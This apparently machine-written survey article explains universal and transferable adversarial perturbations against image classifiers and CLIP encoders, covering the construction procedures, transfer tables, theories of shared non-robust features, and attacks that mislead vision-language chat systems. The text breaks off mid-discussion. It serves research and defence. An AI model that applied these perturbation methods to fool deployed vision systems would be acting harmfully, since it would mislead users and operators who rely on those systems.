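# Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks as Evidence of Weaknesses Shared Across Minds

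## What universal and transferable attacks are

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning system's input that makes the system give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied such attacks since the early 2000s, at first on spam filters and later mostly on programs that recognise images. They found that some attacks are universal, meaning that one fixed change misleads a system on most of the inputs it receives. Attacks are also often transferable, meaning that a change worked out against one system misleads other systems that the attacker has never examined.

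If systems trained separately by different people fail on the same inputs, the weakness may come from something they share, such as the data they learned from. People learn from much the same world, so they might have some of these weaknesses too, as might any mind that learns from experience. That claim goes far beyond what the experiments measured directly.

### Classifiers, boundaries and a panda

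Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. An image classifier takes a photograph, stored as a long list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in many of the experiments, has 1,000 labels. Every possible photograph can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. Training divides this space into regions, each with a label, and the surface where the label changes is called the decision boundary. An ordinary photograph of a panda lies inside the panda region, and the attacker looks for a small change to its pixel values that moves it across the boundary.

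In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published what became the standard illustration of an adversarial example. They took a panda photograph that GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, labelled correctly, and moved every pixel value up or down by the same amount, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. They chose each direction using the gradient, which shows whether raising a pixel value would increase or decrease the network's error. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph a gibbon, although it looks the same as the original to a person.

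An adversarial example is an input of this sort, altered or built on purpose so that a system errs on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, give the usual formal version. Let $f$ be a classifier that correctly assigns the label $y$ to an image $x$. Then $x^*$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x^*) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x^*) \leq B,$$

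where $d$ measures the distance between two images and $B$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Some experimenters measure distance by the largest change to any one pixel value. Others use the root mean square deviation, a kind of typical change across all the pixel values. Either way, a success rate means little without the budget beside it.

### Universality over inputs, transfer over systems

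Universality concerns how many inputs an attack works on, and transferability concerns how many systems it works on. Writers often conflate the two, but Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, list them as separate terms. A universal attack is a single perturbation $\delta$ for which $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$ on most inputs $x$. A transferable attack misleads both the source model $f_s$ it was built against and a separate target model $f_t$, and it can use a different $\delta$ for each input.

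The common measure of success is the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose classification changes under the attack. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, for the share of examples that misled the source model and also misled the target. If an attack misleads the source on 50 pictures out of 100, and 40 of those 50 also mislead the target, the survey's rate is 80 per cent, though only 40 of the 100 pictures misled both systems.

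An attack can be universal without being transferable, or transferable without being universal. One experiment by Liu and colleagues produced two of the four possible combinations. They took five ImageNet classifiers and 100 images that all five labelled correctly, and computed a separate perturbation for each image. Tiny perturbations, with an average deviation between 1.2 and 1.6 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, always misled the classifier they were computed for, but the other four still labelled between 84 and 100 per cent of the images correctly. These attacks were not universal, because each was made for a single image, and they were not transferable, because they rarely misled the other classifiers. Liu and colleagues also mapped the surroundings of one image and found that one classifier had a small hole in its region of correct answers that the others lacked, which offers a partial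 explanation for why the attacks didn't transfer.

Perturbations with a deviation of about 23 lowered the other classifiers' accuracy to between 5 and 39 per cent, while random noise of about the same size left it between 67 and 86 per cent. So the attack transferred, and the size of the perturbations alone does not explain why. It was not a universal attack, because each picture required its own perturbation.

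The clearest example of an attack that is universal but does not transfer is theoretical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It computes a score $w^\top x + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights, one for each pixel, and gives one answer for positive scores and the other for negative. Adding the pattern $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ raises the score by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, the step size times the sum of the absolute weights, whatever the image $x$. One fixed pattern therefore pushes every 3 towards the 7s by the same amount, and its negative pushes every 7 the other way. With a step of a quarter of the pixel range, the error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. The same pattern would not change the score of another linear classifier whose weights $w'$ satisfy $w'^\top \mathrm{sign}(w) = 0$. Two classifiers that learned the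 same task from similar data will seldom be so unrelated, so this example shows only that universality without transfer is possible. A practical example is harder to find. A taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, mentions a universal attack on the malware detector of the security firm Cylance, but that finding concerns a single product.

An attack can also be both universal and transferable. Liu and colleagues note that in 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors found single patterns that work across different images and also transfer to other ImageNet classifiers.

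### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives the wrong answer $y^*$ that the attacker chose, so that $f(x^*) = y^*$.

Targeted attacks transfer much less often. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the targeted examples produced the chosen label every time on their source model, but at most 4 per cent of the time on the other classifiers. The rate rose when the researchers built each example against four classifiers at once and allowed a larger perturbation. The fifth classifier then gave the chosen label for between 11 and 46 per cent of the images, depending on which classifier they had held out. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports an average expected targeted transfer rate of 0.02, with no starting image having an expected rate above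 0.6, and concludes that whether any individual example will transfer is difficult to predict.

Two systems can both fail on an input without sharing a weakness in any interesting sense. For example, one might answer "orange" and the other "umbrella". But there is some evidence that errors agree. Among images that two classifiers both got wrong, Liu and colleagues found that the pair gave the same wrong label between 12 and 40 per cent of the time, with 999 wrong labels available. Wrong answers need not be spread evenly over those labels, so comparing the result with pure chance overstates it a little, but that much agreement is hard to attribute to chance.

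Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it, and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the learned parameters. A black-box attacker can use transfer by building an attack against a substitute system that is open to inspection, then trying it on the closed one.

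Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service, without knowing anything about its training data or models. Its labels also differed from ImageNet's. Of the targeted images they had built against several classifiers at once, 76 per cent received labels irrelevant to the true content, and 18 per cent received labels close in meaning to the target label. A photograph of a pug, altered towards "sea lion", received labels including "sea seal" and "ocean". The researchers judged closeness by eye, so the 18 per cent is approximate. This black-box case is the relevant one for studying human weaknesses, because nobody can compute gradients through a brain and an attack of this sort could reach people only by transfer.

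### The discovery of 2013

Adversarial inputs are older than deep learning. NIST traces them to work of 2004 on linear spam filters, with a theoretical forerunner in 1988, and credits Biggio and co-authors with finding a gradient-based method in 2013 independently of the group that gave adversarial examples their name. That group was Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their best-known pictures show a school bus and other ordinary things, each with a slight alteration, all of which a network labelled "ostrich". (Many inputs, one wrong answer, and still not a universal attack, because each picture had its own perturbation.)

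Szegedy and colleagues also split MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, into two halves with no image in common and trained networks on each. If adversarial examples came from the accidents of a particular training set, examples built against a network from one half should have affected a network from the other no more than random noise did. The perturbed digits produced a 5.9 per cent error rate on the network from the other half, slightly above the 2.4 per cent for random noise of similar strength. The gap was much larger when they amplified the perturbations, with an error rate of 43 per cent against 2.7 per cent for noise.

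Liu and colleagues repeated the study of transfer on ImageNet partly because simple images of ten digits are a narrow basis for conclusions about learning in general. The networks in both studies are now outdated, but the vulnerability remains. In March 2025 NIST still described defence against adversarial examples as a well-known challenge, and noted that the most promising methods either reduce accuracy or require a lot of computation.

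### What "independently trained" leaves in common

Szegedy and colleagues split their training data into two halves with no digit images in common, but all the images came from the same collection. "Independently trained" usually means only that the systems went through separate training runs. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes levels of transfer by whether the systems share architecture, data or task. The list should also include ancestry and training method.

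- Data. Two systems may have learned from the same examples, from different examples out of one collection, or from collections that different people gathered. Even in the last case the photographs may show the same sorts of things from the same sorts of angles.
- Architecture, the layout of the network. Its effect can be weaker than one would guess. ResNet-50, one of Liu and colleagues' five classifiers, correctly labelled 17 per cent of the images made against VGG-16, a network of a different design, and 18 and 21 per cent of those made against two other ResNets.
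- Task. Clarifai's labels differed from those of the source models, and *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) reports effective targeted attacks between classifiers with no labels in common. Both systems still had the job of naming what is in a picture.
- Ancestry. Organisations increasingly take a model that someone else has trained and adapt it, as NIST observes. If two products descend from the same base model, an attack that works on both may only show that they inherited the same flaw.
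- Training method. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a standard network with one that had undergone adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct answers to the training data. Examples from the standard network caused 19.6 per cent errors on the hardened one, and examples from the hardened network caused 40.9 per cent on the standard one. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found something similar for targeted attacks, which largely failed to transfer from ordinary source models and did much better from models with some training for robustness, up to a point.

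A result about transfer is informative in proportion to how few of these things the two systems share.

### Wrong by what standard?

Suppose an altered picture of a cat leads ten classifiers to answer "dog". If the alteration has effectively painted a convincing dog over the cat, the classifiers are right and the picture reveals no weakness. If the picture still shows a cat, they have a shared exploit, which is an input, or a kind of input, that makes several systems err in the same direction. Telling these cases apart requires a standard independent of the classifiers, because they agree in both cases and a fooling rate only counts changed answers.

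Tests on machines usually use human judgement as the standard for what counts as an error. Wiyatno and colleagues' definition even requires that an adversarial example resemble a valid input to a human. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out that this standard doesn't work when people are also being tested. If an error meant a departure from human judgement, nobody could build an adversarial example for a human. They instead define an error as a mistake about the correct answer, and give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, which has a right answer whatever people guess in a hurry. They also drop the common requirement that the change be invisible, since a change that alters what someone sees is by definition visible to them.

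Arithmetic can't settle the correct label for an image, and Elsayed and colleagues concede that it is philosophically difficult to define the true class of an image that no longer depicts a real scene. They assume that a small perturbation doesn't change the class, so the correct label is the one people gave the unaltered photograph. In effect, they use the judgement of people who had plenty of time as the standard for people who had little. This is reasonable for images of cats and dogs, but there may be no such standard for contested beliefs or matters of taste, where it's much harder to say that anyone has been exploited.

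People share some errors. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, an error that can be checked with a ruler. Wiyatno and colleagues mention the view that the illusion reflects an expectation learned by people who live among rectangular buildings. If so, people acquire this weakness from common surroundings, much as classifiers might acquire one from common data. The analogy is suggestive, but people discovered illusions by hand, and the analogy does not establish that a perturbation computed against a network will work on a person.

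Whether transfer among trained networks tells us anything about people, or about reasoners better than people, depends a good deal on which shared ingredient causes the weakness. If the cause is the architecture or training method, a brain may well escape it. If the cause is the data or the task, people are more exposed, and so perhaps is a system that outperforms them at the same task. Reflective reasoners complicate the question because they can examine and revise their own judgements and reasons. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines knows they are equal, even though they still look unequal. None of the classifiers in these experiments could do anything comparable.

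## One perturbation that misleads many image classifiers

Liu and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every photograph. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that a single perturbation could reliably mislead a network on almost any photograph. The same perturbation also misled networks of a different design about half the time.

Their definition puts two constraints on the pattern $v$. If photographs $x$ come from a distribution $\mu$ and $f$ is the classifier, then $v$ is universal when

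$$\lVert v \rVert_p \leq \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big) \geq 1-\delta.$$

The first constraint sets the perturbation budget at $\xi$. The second requires $v$ to change the label of a randomly chosen photograph with probability at least $1-\delta$. (So $\delta$ is now the share of photographs that may escape, and no longer the perturbation itself.)

The researchers measured the perturbation's size in two ways. Under the maximum norm they set $\xi = 10$, so no pixel value moves by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Under the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, they set $\xi = 2{,}000$. Each limit is about 4 per cent of the corresponding norm of an average ImageNet photograph, and people can barely see the difference. The maximum-norm limit also keeps the changes smaller than those in Liu and colleagues'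 transfer experiment, where the typical change was about 23.

### Building the pattern

The procedure starts with a blank pattern, $v = 0$, and a sample of photographs, which it takes one at a time.

1. Add the current $v$ to the next photograph. If the network's label has already changed, go on to another photograph.
2. If the label has not changed, find the smallest extra change $\Delta v$ that carries this photograph, with $v$ already added, across the decision boundary.
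3. Add $\Delta v$ to $v$.
4. If $v$ is now over budget, replace it with the nearest pattern inside the budget. Under the maximum norm, this means cutting every change larger than 10 back to 10.

After each full pass, the researchers check the fooling rate on the sample and begin another pass if it is still below $1-\delta$. Several passes may be needed because a push that moves one photograph across the boundary can move another back.

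The procedure looks for any universal pattern within the size limit, not the smallest one. When the researchers shuffled the sample, they got a different pattern each time. Five patterns for GoogLeNet looked alike but were almost at right angles to one another as vectors, which means that a network has many universal patterns.

### Fooling rates on the source network

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on six networks trained on ImageNet. They built each pattern from 10,000 training photographs, about ten for every label, and tested it on 50,000 others. Under the maximum norm, the fooling rate on the network each pattern was built for ranged from 77.8 per cent for VGG-19 to 93.7 per cent for VGG-F. The rates were almost the same on the photographs used to build the patterns, so the patterns generalised to new photographs. A pattern built from only 500 photographs, with no examples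 of at least half of the 1,000 labels, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of the test set. These fooling rates are not quite error rates, because some of the changed labels were wrong to begin with.

Random noise changes far fewer labels. On the network CaffeNet, noise with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 changed 10 per cent of labels, while a universal pattern of the same norm changed 85 per cent. A perturbation computed for one random photograph, the sum of the perturbations computed for the whole sample, and the average ImageNet image also did much worse than the universal pattern at comparable sizes.

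For the maximum norm, the baseline comes from *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018), which reports fooling rates between 8.4 and 12.9 per cent for noise within the same budget of 10 on the same six networks. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of universal patterns, because noise spread evenly between −10 and 10 has a typical change of about 6, while a computed pattern can change most pixels by the full 10.

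### Transfer between the six networks

The researchers then added each pattern to the test photographs and tested the other five networks on the altered photographs. The table gives Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' fooling rates in per cent, with the source network in the rows and the target network in the columns.

| Source | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
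| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 84.0 |

The thirty transfer rates average 52 per cent. VGG-19's pattern fooled every other network on more than 53 per cent of photographs. The lowest rate in the table, 39.2 per cent for GoogLeNet's pattern on VGG-16, is more than four times the rate for random noise on that network.

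Perturbations transfer better between networks with similar architectures. The four highest transfer rates, all above 71 per cent, occur within two pairs of similar networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are versions of one design with different numbers of layers, and VGG-F, despite its name, is a shallow network built much like CaffeNet. No other pair exceeds 64 per cent. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites two other groups who found that perturbations for related architectures resemble each other.

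Resemblance between networks can't fully explain transfer, though, because two networks resemble each other equally but their patterns can transfer at different rates. VGG-16's pattern fooled GoogLeNet on 56.5 per cent of photographs, while GoogLeNet's fooled VGG-16 on 39.2 per cent. The gap between VGG-16 and VGG-F is wider, at 63.4 per cent one way and 42.1 the other. Some networks produce patterns that transfer better overall, with those from VGG-16 and VGG-19 averaging over 61 per cent on other networks and GoogLeNet's averaging 43. So a single low transfer rate is weak evidence that two networks have different weaknesses, since a pattern made on the other network might have transferred better.

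All six are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small learned filters, and all learned the same 1,000 labels from the same photographs. The table shows that changing the design within this family does not remove the weakness, but it can't separate the effect of the data from that of the family. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites this work and its extensions to other visual tasks as evidence that universality is fundamental to adversarial examples, not an artefact of specific architectures. That may be right, but six closely related networks are not enough to establish it.

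### Why one pattern is enough

For any photograph $x$, let $r(x)$ be the smallest perturbation that changes its label. This vector is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it gives the direction that the nearest part of the boundary faces. If these directions were unrelated across photographs, no single pattern could do much better than random noise. Random noise needs a Euclidean norm of about 20,000 to change most labels, whereas the universal patterns had a norm one tenth as large.

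Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore collected the vectors $r(x)$ for many photographs on CaffeNet, scaled them to equal length, and used the singular values of the resulting matrix to count how many independent directions are needed to describe them. A small number of directions accounted for most of the variation, which is not true of random vectors. The researchers then drew a random pattern from the 100 leading directions and tried it on photographs they had not used to find those directions. It fooled the network on nearly 38 per cent of these photographs, compared with 10 per cent for unrestricted noise and 85 per cent for the computed pattern.

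A year later, in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, the same group (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) argued that alignment was only part of the explanation. They began with a difficulty that also appears in Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier of 3s and 7s. Where the boundary is flat, a pattern that pushes every 3 towards the 7s also pushes every 7 deeper into its own region, so one fixed pattern can fool the classifier on at most half of a balanced set. But if the boundary curves around the photograph, a step along $v$ in either direction takes the photograph out of its region.

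They proved a version of this. Suppose every photograph lies at distance 1 from the boundary. Suppose also that there are $m$ independent directions, the same ones for nearly all photographs, along which the region around each photograph mostly fits inside a disc of radius $1/\kappa$. Then a universal pattern exists with a norm of roughly

$$\frac{\kappa^{-1}}{\sqrt{m}} + \kappa^{-1/2},$$

leaving out a factor that depends on $\delta$. The sharper the curvature $\kappa$, the smaller the pattern can be.

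They tested the idea on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Using only 100 pictures, they found the directions in which the network's boundary curved most, and drew random patterns from those directions. These patterns fooled the network on nearly 85 per cent of new pictures, about the same share as the 2016 procedure achieved with at least 2,000 pictures. Patterns drawn from the aligned directions alone fooled it far less often.

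The theorem assumes that different photographs share their curved directions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that curvature is a property of a single point on the boundary, and that there is no reason in advance to expect its directions to match at other points. For LeNet, the group checked this on 1,000 pictures they had not used to find the directions, and found the curvature there too. For the larger ImageNet networks, they mostly showed cross-sections of the boundary, which is weaker evidence.

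The directions along which decision boundaries curve also overlapped between networks. LeNet shared some of them with a network of another design, and VGG-16's boundary usually curved along directions found on CaffeNet. This overlap describes transfer geometrically but doesn't explain why separately trained networks have boundaries that curve in the same places. One proposal is that the networks learn the same non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right label on ordinary photographs but that a small change to the image can reverse.

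### Where the fooled photographs go

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also examined which wrong labels GoogLeNet gave, which fooling rates don't show. They drew a diagram with one point for each label, and an arrow from label $i$ to label $j$ if the pattern caused most photographs of $i$ to be classified as $j$. The diagram had separate clusters, and in each cluster most of the arrows led to one label. The procedure didn't target these dominant labels, since it was designed only to change the answer. The researchers guessed that such labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so changing an image in almost any direction tends to move it into one of those regions.

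That diagram covers only one network. A similar diagram for VGG-16, under the same pattern, would be needed to tell whether both networks' predictions collapse into the same labels or are merely wrong.

### Patterns built without photographs

The 2016 procedure needs sample photographs, but in *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) built universal patterns without any. They fed the network only the pattern and adjusted the pattern to maximise activity in every convolutional layer at once, on the theory that a pattern that strongly activates the filters will mask any photograph it is added to. With the same budget of 10, their patterns fooled the source network on 44 to 82 per cent of photographs and other networks on an average of 41 per cent. Patterns built from photographs averaged 54 per cent when transferred among the same five networks.

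In the 2018 follow-up, Mopuri and colleagues gave the procedure the average and range of ordinary pixel values, still without using any ImageNet photographs, and raised the average transfer rate to 45 per cent across six networks. The pattern for ResNet-152 fooled CaffeNet slightly more often than it fooled ResNet-152. The method also worked on networks that outline the objects in a scene and networks that estimate depth.

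The weakness may still depend on the data, even though the attacker worked without photographs. The networks had all learned from ImageNet, and their filters, which the patterns exploit, are a product of that training. Mopuri and Garg also ran a better test, which was to change the networks' own training data. They took patterns built against ImageNet networks and tried them on networks of the same (in one case nearly the same) design trained on Places-205, a collection of photographs of scenes. The fooling rate changed by 19 to 30 percentage points for the 2016 patterns and by 4 to 19 points for Mopuri and Garg's own.

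If the published 2016 rates are the right baseline, even the patterns that weakened most would still fool the new networks on over half of the photographs. So a good part of the weakness remains when the data and labels change but the architecture stays the same. But both collections contain ordinary photographs, and filters that respond to edges and textures would be useful for either.

### Patterns that carry across CLIP encoders

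All six networks in the table are long obsolete. More recent evidence comes from CLIP, a training method that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP trains two networks together, one for pictures and one for text, so that each picture's representation is close to its own caption's representation and far from those of other captions. The picture network, or image encoder, can then classify a photograph by finding the label whose text representation is nearest to the photograph's. Developers also build these encoders into chat systems that answer questions about pictures.

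Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, built universal patterns against pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders and tested them on nine encoders outside the pools. They chose patterns that made an encoder's representation of the altered picture differ as much as possible from its representation of the original, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 12. They measured success as the share of accuracy lost, so an encoder that drops from 80 per cent correct to 20 per cent has lost 75 per cent. The average loss across the nine encoders and eight collections of pictures was 69 per cent for the pool of 16, 74 for the pool of 32 and 76 for the pool of 64, compared with 48 per cent for a pattern built against one encoder. On ImageNet photographs the losses were lower, between 56 and 63 per cent.

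Judging by the dataset names, the target encoders share little training data with the encoders in the pools. Two of the nine targets were trained on a dataset also used by at least one encoder in the smallest pool. That number rises to three for the middle pool and four for the largest. The other five targets are OpenAI's own encoders, and no encoder in any of the pools was trained on their dataset.

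Datasets with different names could easily contain the same photographs, though. Most of the source encoders were trained on very large collections gathered from places like Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Huang and colleagues don't report how many images these collections share. They note that the makers of LAION and DataComp, two of the largest, have not described their images in detail, and that the size of the collections makes a full analysis difficult. The increase in the attack's success with larger pools is also hard to interpret, because larger pools both contain more encoders and share more named datasets with the targets.

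Huang and colleagues also tested an older pattern built against three ordinary ImageNet classifiers. This is a cleaner comparison because the source and target networks had different training sets and training tasks. The CLIP encoders lost 51 per cent of their accuracy on average, about as much as with the best earlier pattern designed for CLIP. Datasets of tiny images raised that average considerably, and the loss on ImageNet photographs was 31 per cent. There was no random-noise control, but another published pattern reduced the encoders' accuracy by only about 3 per cent, so not every perturbation has a large effect.

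Two further experiments point to the encoders' training data as a cause, and suggest that it mattered more than the photographs used to build the pattern. When the researchers used a different set of photographs, the average loss changed only slightly, from 69 to 65 per cent. Patterns built against ordinary CLIP encoders look like buildings with scraps of nonsense lettering, but those built against encoders fine-tuned on satellite pictures look like satellite pictures, whichever photographs the researchers used.

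There are also hints that different systems make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues show a photograph of a mountain river with a universal pattern added. LLaVA called it a book cover with a river on it, and MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 also described the cover of a book. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 use the same image encoder, which may explain their agreement, but LLaVA's encoder comes from a different developer. This is only one picture, which the researchers chose as an illustration. Systems that share an encoder can also differ in how vulnerable they are. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same OpenAI encoder, but on one captioning test the strongest pattern reduced OpenFlamingo's score by 53 per cent and LLaVA's by 30 per cent.

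Architecture still affects transfer among CLIP encoders. Patterns built against convolutional encoders transferred poorly to transformers, which most of the newer encoders use, but patterns built against transformers also worked on convolutional encoders. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) suggests that transfer between chat systems with different encoders is often limited because the encoders rely on different regions of the same picture. A pattern that disrupts the regions one encoder relies on may not disrupt those used by another.

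### Training against the patterns

Retraining VGG-F on perturbed photographs made it only somewhat harder to fool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal patterns for the network and trained it for five more passes through its training set, adding one of the ten to about half of the photographs and keeping the correct labels. A new pattern computed against the retrained network fooled it on 76.2 per cent of test photographs, compared with 93.7 per cent before. After a second round with ten new patterns, the rate was 80.0 per cent, and no later round brought it below 76.2 per cent.

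The 2017 analysis explains why this helps so little. The shared curved directions contain many patterns nearly at right angles to one another, so a network can learn to resist ten of them and still be fooled by the rest.

Adversarial training on perturbations computed separately for each picture works better, but its protection is limited. Huang and colleagues tested two CLIP encoders that other groups had trained this way, against changes of at most 2 to any pixel value. The encoders lost only 13 and 7 per cent of their accuracy to universal patterns measured by the maximum norm, but 58 and 27 per cent to those measured by the Euclidean norm. Both lost about 96 per cent to a visible patch pasted onto the picture, though some of that loss may occur simply because the patch covers part of the picture.

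## Why separately trained classifiers share weaknesses

A perturbation built against one network can mislead another only if it moves the picture towards a decision boundary in both. Two linear classifiers are enough to show how much agreement this takes. Let them score a picture $x$ by $w_1^\top x$ and $w_2^\top x$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are directions of length 1 with an angle $\theta$ between them, and let each classifier answer "cat" when its score is positive. Take a picture of a cat that scores 1 on both. An attacker who knows only the first classifier shifts the picture by 1.5 in the direction opposite to $w_1$. The first score drops to −0.5, so the first answer changes. The second score drops by

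$$1.5\, w_1^\top w_2 = 1.5\cos\theta.$$

If $\cos\theta$ is 0.8, the drop is 1.2 and the second classifier also gets the cat wrong, but if $\cos\theta$ is 0.5, the drop is only 0.75 and the second classifier is still correct. An attack of this size transfers up to an angle of about 48 degrees.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other, as it did between VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Suppose $\cos\theta$ is 0.8 but the second classifier scores the cat at 1.4. An attack of size 1.5 along $w_2$ misleads both classifiers, while an attack of the same size along $w_1$ leaves the second classifier's score at 0.2, so it still labels the image a cat.

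An attack on one linear classifier would barely affect an unrelated one. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the attack would move the second classifier's score by about 0.03. Real networks aren't linear, and their most sensitive directions vary from picture to picture. Even so, something must make separately trained networks agree much more closely than they would by chance, and researchers disagree about what it is.

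### Networks trained on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks agree because they learn the same non-robust features from similar data. They define a feature as any function $g$ that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry it looks, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

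$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, g(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst change within a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\, g(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

Standard training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, whether it is an animal's ears or a faint texture that people never notice. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on unaltered images, but an attacker can change an image slightly so that the feature points to the wrong label.

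To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on ordinary pictures and then used it to build a new training set. For each picture, say of a dog, they chose another class, say cat, added a small perturbation that made the network classify it as a cat, and labelled the result "cat". To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

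In one version, the researchers chose each picture's new label at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. The table gives the percentage accuracy on ordinary test pictures for CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
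| Attacked pictures, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Attacked pictures, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The second network recognised ordinary cats well above the 10 per cent expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that ordinary pictures of cats also contain. If the perturbations had exploited a quirk of the first network unrelated to cats, the second network would have learned to associate that quirk with the label "cat". It would then have had no basis for recognising ordinary photographs of cats, which wouldn't contain the quirk.

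In the version with random labels, a new network might still learn from robust features, because an attack can strengthen such a feature slightly without coming close to reversing it. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that these slight changes could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88 per cent.

The fixed rule closes the loophole, as the original researchers explained in their replies to critics (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*). Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by at most 0.1. If the rule relabels every dog as "cat", the feature is still about −0.9 in the pictures with that label, so a network that relied on it would call ordinary dogs cats. Under the fixed rule, a network that relied on what a person can see in the pictures would therefore give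 wrong answers on the test. This makes the score of 43.7 per cent stronger evidence than the score of 63.3 per cent.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was only copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that it couldn't be copying the weights, because the experiment also worked when the two networks had different architectures. It could be copying the features, which was their own hypothesis. A network that copied only useless features would have done badly on ordinary pictures.

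Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features from the data. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network's internal representations of the two nearly matched. The new pictures mostly kept the features that this network used. A second network, trained on them in the standard way, classified ordinary pictures accurately and resisted attacks fairly well. When the researchers used a standard network to make the pictures, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. So vulnerability can depend on the data even when the training method stays the same, although the data that produced resistance were made using an adversarially trained network.

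### Do the architectures that learn these features inherit the attacks?

If shared features cause transfer, attacks from a network should transfer best to architectures that readily learn the features it uses. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to build a fixed-rule training set of wrongly labelled pictures, and trained five other architectures on it. They then measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 transferred to ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. Attacks transferred more often to the architectures that had scored higher on ordinary test pictures after training on the wrongly labelled ones.

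This result links the two phenomena more directly than the relabelling experiment does, but five architectures is a small sample. Networks that resemble a ResNet-50 might do better on both measures for some other reason. The experiment is also weak evidence about learners that aren't image classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that some predictive features may be learnable only by certain architectures. If so, a very different learner could train on the same photographs without acquiring the weakness.

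### Attacks that exploit one network's accidents

Some attacks exploit accidents of a single network instead of predictive patterns. Nakkiran (2019) built such attacks in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He trained one source network on CIFAR-10 and ten more with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. He then searched for perturbations that pushed the source network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping the other ten on the right answer.

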